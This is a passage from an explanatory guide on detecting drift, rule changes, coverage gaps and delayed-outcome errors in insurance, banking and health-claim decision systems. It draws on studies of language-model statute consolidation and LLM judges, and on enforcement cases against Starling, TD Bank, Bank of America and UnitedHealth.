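Suppose a home insurer used to receive 80% of its claims from customers who bought through its website and 20% from customers who bought through brokers, and the mix has moved to 60/40:

| Sales channel | Baseline, q | Now, p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Term |
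|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| Brokers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is about 0.20. Both shares moved by 20 points, but the brokers' term is more than twice as large because their share doubled, while the website's fell by only a quarter. For a numerical field such as claim size, staff first divide the range into bands, often ten, each containing a tenth of the baseline cases.

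By custom, a value below 0.1 means no significant change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and anything higher means a major one, though some firms set the upper threshold at 0.2. These thresholds are rules of thumb from credit scoring, and the formula doesn't link them to errors. A value of 0.20 can be harmless, and a much smaller one can matter if the model handles the growing category badly.

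The thresholds also ignore the number of cases. When nothing has changed, random variation alone produces an average index of about

(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where B is the number of categories, and n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With ten bands and 100 cases in each period, that is 0.18, so a small office would often get a warning about nothing. With two sales channels, 12,000 baseline claims and 1,000 current ones, it is only 0.001. A move from 80/20 to 75/25 would then give an index of 0.014. Chance would produce a value that high in fewer than one month in a thousand, yet the customary thresholds classify it as no change. A firm can do better by calculating how much the index varies by chance at its own volumes, and then deciding how large a shift would matter for its decisions.

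New categories need a separate alert. If a product did not exist in the baseline period, q is 0 and the index is infinite. Software usually replaces the zero with a small number, which largely determines the result. For a new product with 10% of claims, the index is 0.70 if the replacement is 0.01%, but 0.22 if it is 1%. It is simpler to raise an alert at the first case from any product, place or customer type missing from the baseline, because that case may fall outside the scope record.

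An insurer can also miss a gradual change if it compares each month with the one before. If the brokers' share rises by two points a month for ten months, the month-to-month index never exceeds 0.003, while the index against a fixed baseline climbs to 0.20. Separate indices for each field can also miss a change in how the fields combine. If large claims move from houses to flats while the overall shares of large claims and of flats stay the same, neither field's index changes.

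If only the rule changes, the index stays near zero, because p and q differ only by random variation in each category. Monitoring the system's decisions instead doesn't help, because an unchanged model gives the same answers to the same mix of cases. At the leak insurer, both indices would have stayed near zero all year while errors accumulated, unless the monitored fields included the version of the policy wording.

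### A register of rules and the systems that use them

To notice when a rule changes, a firm has to monitor the rules themselves. A rule register lists every rule the firm's systems apply, with each version's start and end dates, the products it affects and the systems that use it.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example must identify everyone who holds more than 25% of an ordinary company, and an amendment lowers the threshold to 15% for applications from 1 July 2026. The register might contain these entries:

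| Rule and version | Start | End | Products | Systems that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary companies, above 25% | 1 January 2020 | 1 July 2026 | Business accounts, business loans | Account-opening rules engine, staff assistant, loan-risk model |
| Ordinary companies, above 15% | 1 July 2026 | None set | Business accounts, business loans | Account-opening rules engine, staff assistant, loan-risk model |
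| High-risk companies, above 10% | 1 January 2020 | None set | Business accounts | Account-opening rules engine, staff assistant |

Each entry also needs a link to the legal text, a note of which date determines the version that applies (here the date of application) and a person responsible for the entry. A document store usually lacks the table's last column, which shows that the amendment affects three systems. The update is therefore not finished when the bank's programmers have edited only the rules engine. If a supplier runs one of the systems, the entry should name the supplier and the contact who confirms the update.

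Code can compare the register with the systems every night. Each system logs the version it applied to each case, and the code raises an alert if that version was not in force on the selecting date. The code can also check volumes. If policies renew evenly through the year, a twelfth of them should move to a new wording each month, so something is wrong if the log shows none moving after the first month. These checks can detect a rule shift that the PSI misses. They don't work on a scoring model, which has no version to log, but the register can record the period the model's training data came from, so that any later amendment prompts a review.

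None of this helps if nobody has entered the new rule, so somebody has to follow new statutes, court rulings and suppliers' notices. Official sources can be slow. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) describes a German data protection act that took effect on 14 May 2024 and that the government's website of current federal law still had not incorporated more than fourteen months later. Courts can miss changes too. In October 2019, a German court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium because of noise limits that a new regulation had replaced two years earlier.

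### Using language models to update the rules

Legislatures often publish an amendment as a set of instructions, such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000". Somebody must then apply the instructions to the old text to produce the amended text, a task that lawyers call consolidation.

Prior, Hof and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, on 908 amended provisions from Germany's civil, criminal, commercial and income tax codes. After a single amendment, the model's text matched the correct text exactly in 50.33% of cases. They also tested 117 chains of successive amendments, averaging 2.79 amendments each, and only 20.51% of the final texts matched. Accumulating errors would produce roughly this result, since a model with an independent 50% chance of being right at each step would get about 15% of such chains right.

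The model did not cause all of these errors. Exact matches ranged from 75.93% for the criminal code to 30.16% for the income tax code, and the researchers attribute much of the poor tax result to mistakes in extracting text from PDFs. They also mention earlier systems that used hand-written patterns instead of a language model. One reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured Japanese files, while a Greek one that worked from inconsistent PDFs reached 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry et al., 2025) reports a success rate of more than 63% on a difficult French bill.

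The German results scored about 93% to 99% on standard similarity measures, which made them look much better than they were. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the texts that did not match exactly. In 36 of them, the error materially changed the law within that section, for example by altering a threshold or an exception. Another 12 contained a major change, such as turning "may" into "must". If that sample is typical, roughly a quarter of all single amendments contained a serious legal error. Of the 100 texts, 78 needed only minor corrections, but someone had to find the mistakes first. The researchers recommend treating every output as a draft for a person to check.

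Newer and larger models may do better, but the test left out retroactive amendments, which a rule register has to handle. An insurer can avoid consolidating its own policy wordings by storing the full text of each edition.

### Using language models to catch outdated documents

A firm can also have one language model, called an LLM judge, review another's answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether such judges notice that an answer cites a document that has since been replaced. The researchers used 48 replacements among internet technical standards, because the publisher keeps an exact record of which standard replaced which. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. The judge saw the answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but the researchers removed any sentence that announced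 the replacement.

In some runs, the judges also saw a line from an amendment record giving the cited document's status. When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple program that looks up the record would catch all 48, so the judges added nothing here.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught:

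| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they usually passed the outdated citation without comment. A second random set of deletions had the same effect. The judges may have relied on the record, which is reasonable when nothing suggests it has gaps. Replacing "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not bring their detection rate back up.

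The warning helped three of the judges, but it also caused false alarms. In 48 other answers, the cited document was still in force because a newer one had updated it without replacing it. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these when given only the texts, to none when also given the record, and to eight again when the warning was added. For Gemini, adding the warning raised the number from none to six.

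These results suggest keeping the two checks separate. Ordinary code can look up each cited document in the register, a judge that never sees the register can compare the texts, and a person can examine any disagreement. In this experiment, a lookup in the incomplete record would have caught 24 outdated citations, and either GPT-5.5 or Gemini, using only the texts, would have caught 23 of the other 24. The two checks together would have caught 47 of 48, compared with 33 for GPT-5.5 and 25 for Gemini when they relied on the incomplete record. The person would have had to dismiss the six or eight false alarms.

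An insurer's figures will probably be lower, because an amendment to a policy may look nothing like the clause it changes. The experiment covered whole documents that replaced one another, usually with nearly the same title. When the title had changed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 replacements and Gemma caught only 2, even with no misleading record.

The insurer should also test whether a judge accounts for the date. In the pilot for the same study, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that correctly cited the old document for a date before its replacement existed. Such a judge would flag almost every claim correctly decided under an older wording. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms from 43 to five.

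Models can also make mistakes when they build the amendment record. Shah, Kakade and Patel describe an AI pipeline that extracted 186 links between old and new clauses from Indian rules on rooftop solar power. Two of the researchers checked 34 of the links and found that 5 described no change. The sample is small, but it suggests that a person should approve each entry before the systems rely on it.

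### Checking that nothing is left out

A system can apply the right rule to every case it receives while other cases never reach it. To detect this, the firm needs a count from outside the system. A bank, for example, can compare the number and value of each type of payment in its ledger with what the monitoring system processed. This is called a coverage reconciliation. Comparing by type is important because a missing type with few transactions would barely change the total.

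Staff can also plant test cases. They create a fictitious customer with the name and birth date of someone on a sanctions list, submit an application for them in the usual way, and check that an alert reaches the right desk in time. This tests the whole process, including any filters that come before the screening software. The bank needs a private list of the planted cases so that nobody reports a fictitious customer to the authorities.

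An unexpected lack of alerts is a warning too. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of λ a month, the probability of getting none in t months is

e^(−λt)

A rule that normally produces five alerts a month will have a month with no alerts less than 1% of the time, so one such month justifies an investigation. A rule that averages one alert a month will have an empty month 37% of the time, but three in a row only about 5% of the time. The bank should count alerts separately for each rule, product and list, since a combined total can look normal even when one rule has stopped producing alerts.

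### Starling Bank's missing alerts

UK businesses must not deal with people whose assets the government has frozen, and the Treasury publishes their names in its Consolidated List. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how Starling, an app-based bank, failed to screen for most of them. In January 2023, Starling's compliance staff discovered that the screening software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since at least 1 July 2022.

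The cause was a setting, in place since July 2017, that compared customers with only the 39 of 3,088 listed people who had UK citizenship or residency. After correcting it, Starling rescreened its 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts. Most alerts of this kind are false matches, but the bank found that at least one person on the list had opened an account.

Counting the customers screened would have missed this fault, because the software did check them, though only once every 14 days. It checked them against only 39 of the 3,088 names on the list (1.3%), so the reconciliation would have needed to cover the list as well. Even comparing the published list with the names loaded into the software might not have been enough, since the fault affected the matching. Adding a test customer with a listed name would have worked better. A single test using a name chosen at random from the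 list would have had a 99% chance of exposing the fault, but one using the name of a listed person who lived in the UK would have missed it. Test cases should therefore vary in nationality, country of residence and the date the name was added to the list.

The fault had been there from the start, so any baseline drawn from the bank's own records would have included it, and a PSI would have shown no shift. A low number of alerts might have looked normal, but seven months with none at a bank with millions of customers should have prompted questions. Starling produced no reports on the number of alerts and had no record of testing the software's settings.

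The fault was also partly visible. In March 2021, the FCA had written to Starling that the bank, contrary to its own policy, was screening customers only against people known to live in or have links to the UK. Starling had accepted the risk of missing a sanctioned person who moved to the UK unnoticed.

The misconfiguration was present from the beginning, so it is not an example of drift, and the software had not learned the behaviour from data. But its consequences got worse because the number of customers rose from about 43,000 in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023.

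The FCA fined Starling £28.96 million, partly for a separate failure in which the bank opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing to stop. In one episode, a control that had not updated correctly let 294 people open new accounts after Starling had removed them over financial crime concerns. A test application using a removed customer's details could have revealed the fault within a day.

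### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank's US business deliberately left much more unchecked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), a criminal charge, states that the bank's monitoring system didn't cover domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques, or transfers between TD accounts. From January 2018 to April 2024, the system missed 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion. The two percentages imply that monitored transactions were on average about four times as large as unmonitored ones, so a reconciliation by value alone would have made the gap look smaller.

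TD's managers already knew most of what a reconciliation would have shown. The bank began limiting its monitoring as early as 2008. In 2012, it raised its own risk rating for domestic electronic transfers, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Staff proposed new rules to cover these transfers, but an executive rejected them, and similar proposals in 2019 and 2020 also failed. According to the charge, the main reason was an instruction to keep budgets flat. When managers have chosen to leave a gap, a coverage report can help only if it also goes to someone who can overrule them.

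Some of TD's other failures are closer to distribution shift. In April 2017, the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, but it put no Zelle payments through its monitoring system until March 2020. In August 2020, it began applying two existing rules for wire transfers to Zelle payments. These rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in any 30 days, so the rules were set to flag activity that, in the words of the charge, "effectively could not occur through Zelle".

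The rules could still produce alerts about wire transfers, so a count of alerts for each rule might have looked normal. A count for each product would have shown where alerts were missing. Staff noticed the problem, and one wrote that suspicious Zelle activity "gets lost in the much bigger $ wire category". In late 2021, managers nevertheless suspended a project to write suitable rules.

TD's list of risky countries shows why a register should name the systems that use each rule. The bank regularly updated its main list of high-risk countries, but its monitoring rules used a shorter list that nobody had updated since 2013 except to remove countries. The shorter list omitted the Dominican Republic and Jamaica until at least December 2023, although staff had repeatedly reported suspicious cash withdrawals involving such countries. A nightly comparison would have found that the monitoring system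 still relied on the old list.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. Drift explains only part of this case, since it involved deliberate exclusions and refusals to pay for repairs. The rules were also written by people rather than learned from data.

### Bank of America and other cases from 2026

In a more recent case, Bank of America, the second-largest US bank, admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that it violated anti-money-laundering law between January 2018 and July 2025. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces this law, fined the bank $1.2 billion in October 2026. According to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*, that figure includes a $750 million credit for a penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), so the two amounts overlap.

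The OCC found that Bank of America's monitoring system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions (*OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty*, 2026). The bank had also known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity on to investigators. It reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late and must now search for others it missed (*Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion*, 2026).

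An earlier case against the bank's brokerage, Merrill Lynch, shows in more detail how this can happen. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026), Merrill used Bank of America software called Event Processor, which grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more. By April 2020, the firm's own analyses had shown that some lower-scoring groups would have led to reports to the authorities, but nobody changed the threshold until December 2023. Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

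If the bank had reconciled transactions only as far as the software, it would have counted these as monitored, because Event Processor had received them and raised alerts. The bank would have had to trace them from payment through alerts, groups, investigations and reports, and account for what dropped out at each stage. As at TD, people in the firm knew about the problem and left it in place, so this isn't purely drift either.

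Other US penalties in 2026 involved similar gaps. UBS Financial Services failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency transfers worth over $10 billion, even though FinCEN had penalised it for the same weakness in 2018, according to the law firms Troutman and Miller & Chevalier. The OCC found that American Express's risk assessment had concentrated on deposit accounts and paid too little attention to the firm's main business, credit and charge cards, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds*. If a firm uses such an assessment to decide what to monitor, its coverage figures can look complete while most of its business is missing. The list of what to monitor should come from the ledger and the product catalogue.

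Even a complete reconciliation can't show whether a threshold is set at the right level. To find out what Event Processor's cutoff of 20 missed, somebody had to investigate groups that scored below it. TD had a procedure for this kind of test, but between 2018 and 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 monitoring rules this way.

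## Checking decisions when the right answer arrives late

Monitoring can show a firm that its cases, rules or coverage have changed, but to check whether a particular decision was wrong, the firm needs the right answer. In fraud, claims and money-laundering work, that answer may come months later or not at all, a problem researchers call delayed ground truth. Until it comes, the firm has to rely on substitutes, each of which misses some kinds of error.

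### Why some answers never come

A fraudulent card payment can look exactly like an honest one until the cardholder disputes it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait for such outcomes at 30 to 180 days. Lenders wait 12 to 36 months to see whether a borrower repays, and reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve.

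Other answers never come because the decision prevents them. If a bank declines a payment, the payment doesn't go through, so nobody can dispute it later. An applicant who is refused a loan can't default on it.

| Decision | How the firm might learn that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment approved | The cardholder disputes it |
| Honest payment declined | The customer complains |
| Valid claim refused | The customer appeals |
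| Invalid claim paid | An audit happens to pick the file |
| Money laundering not flagged | The police or another bank uncover it |

Errors in the first row mostly surface by themselves, but errors in the other rows may not. A bank that judged its fraud model only by disputed payments could reduce its recorded errors to zero by declining every payment.

A bank can estimate how many of the payments it declines are legitimate by letting a small random share of them through. Suppose its model flags 10,000 payments a month, and the bank approves 100 of these at random. If 70 turn out to be legitimate, about 70% of all flagged payments are legitimate, give or take nine percentage points. The other 30 are frauds the bank would otherwise have stopped. The bank can't use this method for sanctions matches, because the law forbids those payments.

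Errors in applying a rule are easier to check than missed fraud. Whether a leak exclusion applies, for example, depends on the policy and on facts that are usually in the file. An expert can often work out the right answer on the day of the decision, and in those cases the answer comes late only because nobody reviewed the file sooner.

### Proxy measures

A proxy measure is a number that a firm can calculate without knowing the right answers, and that may move when accuracy falls. The population stability index, which compares two mixes of cases, is one example. Solozobov sorts proxies into seven categories, each with a blind spot:

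| Proxy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | A change in how common fraud is | Concept drift that leaves the scores unchanged |
| Distribution of the inputs | Input shift | Whether the shift does any harm |
| The model's uncertainty | Cases the model finds unfamiliar | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement with a second model | Drift that affects the two differently | Drift that affects both in the same way |
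| Refusal rates and volumes of manual review | Sudden changes in operations | Gradual changes within the normal range |
| Early outcomes, such as the first disputes | Errors that surface quickly | Cases with no outcome yet |
| Answers estimated by another model | Approximate accuracy | Drift in the other model |

One method estimates accuracy by treating the model's scores as true probabilities, so it misses confident mistakes, which are a particular problem after a rule change. Suppose the leak insurer's model gives a 20-day leak a 1% chance of being covered and so refuses the claim. The method counts this refusal as 99% likely to be right, even if the policy has renewed on the 30-day wording and the refusal is wrong.

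Solozobov tested proxies in two papers published in April 2026. The first used about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without outcomes. Some tests changed the inputs, some changed the right answers, and some changed both. A combination of proxies detected every change that involved the inputs, in every monitoring window, but never detected a change in the right answers alone.

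In the second paper, Solozobov repeated the method on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through the platform Lending Club. He tracked the inputs, the scores, the model's confidence and the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how uncertain they are). Changing the inputs raised the stability index by up to 1.84 for the inputs and 0.92 for the scores. Changing only the right answers left all four measures exactly the same in every window.

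The zero follows from the design, because Solozobov calculated every proxy from inputs and outputs that had not changed. An alarm from the proxies also could not show whether a change was harmless or had made the old answers wrong, because the tests that changed both the inputs and the right answers used the same altered inputs as the tests that changed only the inputs.

The perfect detection rate may not carry over to smaller changes, because an increase of 1.84 is more than seven times the value that firms customarily treat as a major shift. False alarms are also a problem. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was statistically significant but none of the results mattered in practice. In the loan data, ordinary change over the years eventually pushed the combined severity score to its maximum, after which only the separate measures could show further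 shift.

Both papers tested only three of the seven categories. The untested ones include disagreement with a second model, which Solozobov expects to reveal some concept drift.

### Disagreement with a second system

A firm can run a second system on the same cases and have a person examine every case where the two disagree. Solozobov describes a version of this at the payments company Adyen, which runs "ghost" models in the background to see where they differ from the live one.

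If both systems give yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, d the share of cases on which they disagree, and b the share on which both are wrong. Then

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

The firm can observe d but not b. At the end of January, the leak insurer's model is wrong on 1% of claims. Suppose the second system is a few lines of code that look up the limit from the renewal date and make no errors. The two systems then disagree on 1% of claims, or ten in every 1,000, and the model is wrong on all ten.

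If the second system is instead another model trained on the same old claims, it will refuse the same ten claims, so the two will never disagree even though each is wrong 1% of the time. A crude second system that gets its rules from a different source is more useful here than a sophisticated one trained on the same data. Even then, disagreement shows only that one system is wrong, and somebody has to find out which.

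### How many claims to audit

In an expert audit, a person who knows the rules decides a sample of cases again. As in the correct-rule test, the auditor should independently find the wording that applies to each case. An auditor who also used the 14-day limit would approve every wrong refusal, however large the sample.

If a share e of the claims contains errors, the probability that n randomly chosen claims include none is (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs

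n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

At the end of January, the model's wrong refusals are the leaks of 15 to 30 days (12% of claims) on the one policy in twelve that has renewed, or 1% of all claims. Suppose the model refuses a fifth of all claims, rightly or wrongly. The sample size then depends on where the auditor looks:

| Claims in the sample | Share with errors | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | 1% | 299 |
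| Refused claims only | 5% | 59 |
| Leaks of 15 to 30 days | 8.3% | 35 |
| Leaks of 15 to 30 days on renewed policies | 100% | 1 |

At 20 minutes a file, the first audit takes about 100 hours, the third takes less than 12, and the last takes 20 minutes. (The formula assumes a large pool of claims. For a batch of exactly 1,000 with ten errors, checking 258 is enough.) To choose the 35 claims, the auditor must know which leaks the new wording affects, and to choose the single claim, must also know that the change takes effect at renewal. Knowing that a rule has changed, and for whom, therefore helps the auditor more than a larger sample does.

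Waiting makes the errors easier to find. By the end of June the model is wrong on 6% of all claims, so a random sample of 49 would be enough to detect the problem. By then, however, the insurer will have wrongly refused about 180 claims.

A targeted audit finds only the kind of error that somebody suspected. It can't detect a mistyped cutoff for another product, and its error rate can't be used to estimate the rate among claims outside the target. A random sample can reveal errors nobody suspected, and it gives an unbiased, though often rough, estimate of the overall error rate. If the auditor finds three errors in 299 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

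The insurer can combine the two by sampling each group separately and weighting the results by the group's share of all claims:

e = Σ wₕ × eₕ

where wₕ is the share of claims in group h and eₕ is the error rate found there. Suppose the auditor checks 100 leaks of 15 to 30 days and finds eight errors, then checks 100 other claims and finds none. The estimated overall rate is 12% × 8% + 88% × 0%, or just under 1%. But finding no errors in 100 claims is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so errors in the second group could affect as many as 2.6% of all claims. The insurer needs a larger random sample to rule that out.

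The auditor should also sample both paid and refused claims. Sampling refusals finds the leak error efficiently, but it would miss a claim that the insurer paid and should have refused under a 7-day holiday-home exclusion. The correct-rule test can help to diagnose an error after an audit finds it.

### Errors that move between groups of customers

An overall error rate can stay the same while the people affected by the errors change. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) simulated this in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, using a fraud model and 500 batches of 1,000 payments. About 4% of the payments were fraudulent. Three in ten payments came from a group of customers, such as the residents of one area, who were no more likely than anyone else to commit fraud.

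After batch 300, a retrained version of the model began to treat membership of the group as a sign of fraud. The researchers then adjusted the threshold to keep the overall decline rate the same, as they say firms normally do after retraining.

| Measure | Before | After | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest payments declined in the group | 11.2% | 25.4% | Not monitored |
| Honest payments declined elsewhere | 11.2% | 5.3% | Not monitored |
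| All payments declined | 12.4% | 12.4% | None in 200 batches |
| Fraud loss per payment | 0.0227 | 0.0238 | None in 200 batches |
| Error ratio, ρ | 0.769 | 0.745 | After 13 batches |

Weighting the first two rows by group size gives a false-decline rate of about 11.3% after the change, almost the same as before. The customers and the fraud stayed the same while the model changed, so strictly this is not distribution shift. But any monitor that tracks only averages would have the same problem if a change in the cases raised errors in one group and lowered them in another.

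The ratio ρ detected the change because it measures how confidently the model makes its mistakes. In the simulation, missing a fraud costs 1 and declining an honest payment costs 0.1. For each wrong decision, ℓ is that cost, and C is the gap between the predicted and the actual cost of declining the payment. The monitor adds these up over the last 20 batches:

ρ = Σℓ / ΣC

Suppose the model gives an honest payment a 10% chance of fraud and declines it. The predicted cost of declining is 0.1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = −0.01, where a negative cost means a saving. The actual cost is 0.1, so the gap is 0.11 and the payment's ratio is 0.1/0.11, or 0.91. If the model had given a 20% chance of fraud, the gap would have been 0.22 and the ratio 0.45. Both mistakes cost 0.1, but the model is more confident in the second, so the second lowers ρ.

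Setting the alarm trigger further below the normal value of ρ reduces false alarms but makes the monitor slower to detect drift and more likely to miss it. In repeated simulations, a trigger three standard deviations below normal detected the drift after 18 batches on average, with a false-alarm rate below 0.5%. At four standard deviations, the average delay was 35 batches. At five standard deviations, the monitor missed one drift in five. When the bias against the group was weaker, even the three-standard-deviation trigger missed 17% of cases.

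The monitor also relies on knowing which payments were fraudulent. Aldridge and Krawciw expect it to run some weeks behind, because this information arrives as customers dispute charges. The simulation also shows which declined payments were fraudulent, but in practice disputes can't show this. A bank would need another source, such as the randomly approved payments described earlier. With only a few of these, the monitor would probably be slower.

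The bank could compare decline rates by group without knowing any outcomes. The rate in the affected group roughly doubled, which would stand out in a single batch containing about 300 of that group's payments. But the bank would have to know which group to check. Aldridge and Krawciw's monitor can raise an alarm without that knowledge, and staff can then search for the affected group.

### Complaints and appeals

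Complaints and appeals cost the firm little to collect and can expose errors that nobody thought to look for. If three customers win appeals over the same clause in a month, the insurer has good reason to audit other claims that depend on it. However, complaints and appeals mostly reveal mistakes that hurt the customer, because customers rarely complain when an insurer pays too much.

Appeals can also come too late to be useful. The leak insurer wrongly refuses about five claims in January. If 12% of customers appeal, probably none of those five customers will.

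The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the error rate among all denials. Let a be the share of denials that customers appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and s the share of the remaining denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal marks a wrong denial and every failed appeal a right one, the overall error rate is

e = a × r + (1 − a) × s

Appeals data show what share of denials patients appealed and what share of those appeals succeeded, but not what share of the unappealed denials were wrong. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) cites figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials,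 and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. At an 80% success rate, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.6%, if every one was wrong.

It is hard to say where in that range the true error rate lies. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the overall error rate. But very ill patients may be unable to appeal even when their cases are strong. A reversal doesn't always prove that the denial was an error, because the patient may have supplied new evidence. Reviewers can also wrongly uphold a denial.

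### The litigation over nH Predict

Appeal figures are central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients.

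The plaintiffs, who include the families of patients who have died, first sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for care. They also allege that staff had to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate".

The complaint's 90% figure covers only denials that patients challenged. The complaint alleges "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of these are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before federal judges, which means the plaintiffs believe this but don't claim to know it directly. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing a study of a different market, the insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. If both figures were right, the reversed denials would make up only about 0.18%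 of all denials, and we still wouldn't know how many of the 99.8% that went unchallenged were wrong.

The company disputes the premise. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a care-planning tool. Its care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, use the estimates to prepare for a patient's discharge and to help schedule reviews. The company says that coordinators can approve care but only physicians can deny it, and that physicians do so by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on the tool. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about the error and appeal rates and says the reversal figure appears to come from the whole market.

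If the plaintiffs are right about how the company used the tool, the error would be a context mismatch. Medicare covers a nursing-facility stay only if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide. An estimate based on similar patients doesn't establish whether a particular patient meets that condition. Suppose the tool correctly predicts that half of a group of patients will need more than 17 days. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would still wrongly cut off half of them. If the company's account is correct, the estimate only affects when someone looks at the case, and a physician applies Medicare's rule.

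As of September 2026, no court had decided between these accounts. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two related claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left for later in the case the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

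That order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's development and use, and about its review by the company's internal AI board. The company doesn't have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs' experts may be unable to rerun it on past cases.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after 2019. The court used the report to decide which documents were relevant and did not rule on whether the denials were wrong. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, when it also brought in naviHealth, the company that runs the tool, to manage these cases. Either change could have raised the rate, so the increase alone can't show the tool's effect.

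On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026). In its answer, filed three days later, the company states that the court has not certified a class, meaning it has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone affected.

The case could end without anyone establishing the error rate. The surviving claims concern who made the decisions, and according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), one proposed measure of damages is how much customers overpaid for their insurance. The court can decide both questions without counting wrong denials. If independent physicians audited 400 denials chosen at random, including ones that patients never appealed, they could estimate, to within about five percentage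 points, the share that failed to follow Medicare's criteria.

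## Correcting past decisions and answering to regulators

When an audit or an appeal confirms that a system has applied the wrong rule, the firm has to stop the error and correct the wrong decisions it has already made. Suppose the leak insurer discovers at the end of June that its model still uses the 14-day limit for every policy. The insurer receives 1,000 claims a month. Since January it has wrongly refused about 180 claims for leaks that lasted 15 to 30 days, all on policies that had renewed on the 30-day wording.

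### Six steps, in order

1. Limit or stop the affected use.
2. Send those cases to people.
3. Find every past decision made under the wrong rule.
4. Correct the rule or the model.
5. Rerun the tests.
6. Decide the old cases again and tell the people affected.

The insurer rarely needs to switch off the whole system. Its model's only errors are among refusals on renewed policies, so a few lines of code can hold those refusals for handlers to review and let other decisions through. The model refuses 200 claims a month, a fifth of the total, and half the policies have renewed, so handlers would get about 100 extra files a month at first. If the insurer knew only that some refusals were wrong, it would have to hold all 200. A bank can't suspend sanctions screening and let payments through unchecked, so it needs a fallback prepared in advance, such as holding payments until staff have checked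 the names.

The handlers need the governing wording in front of them, because some may have picked up the 14-day limit while working with the model for months.

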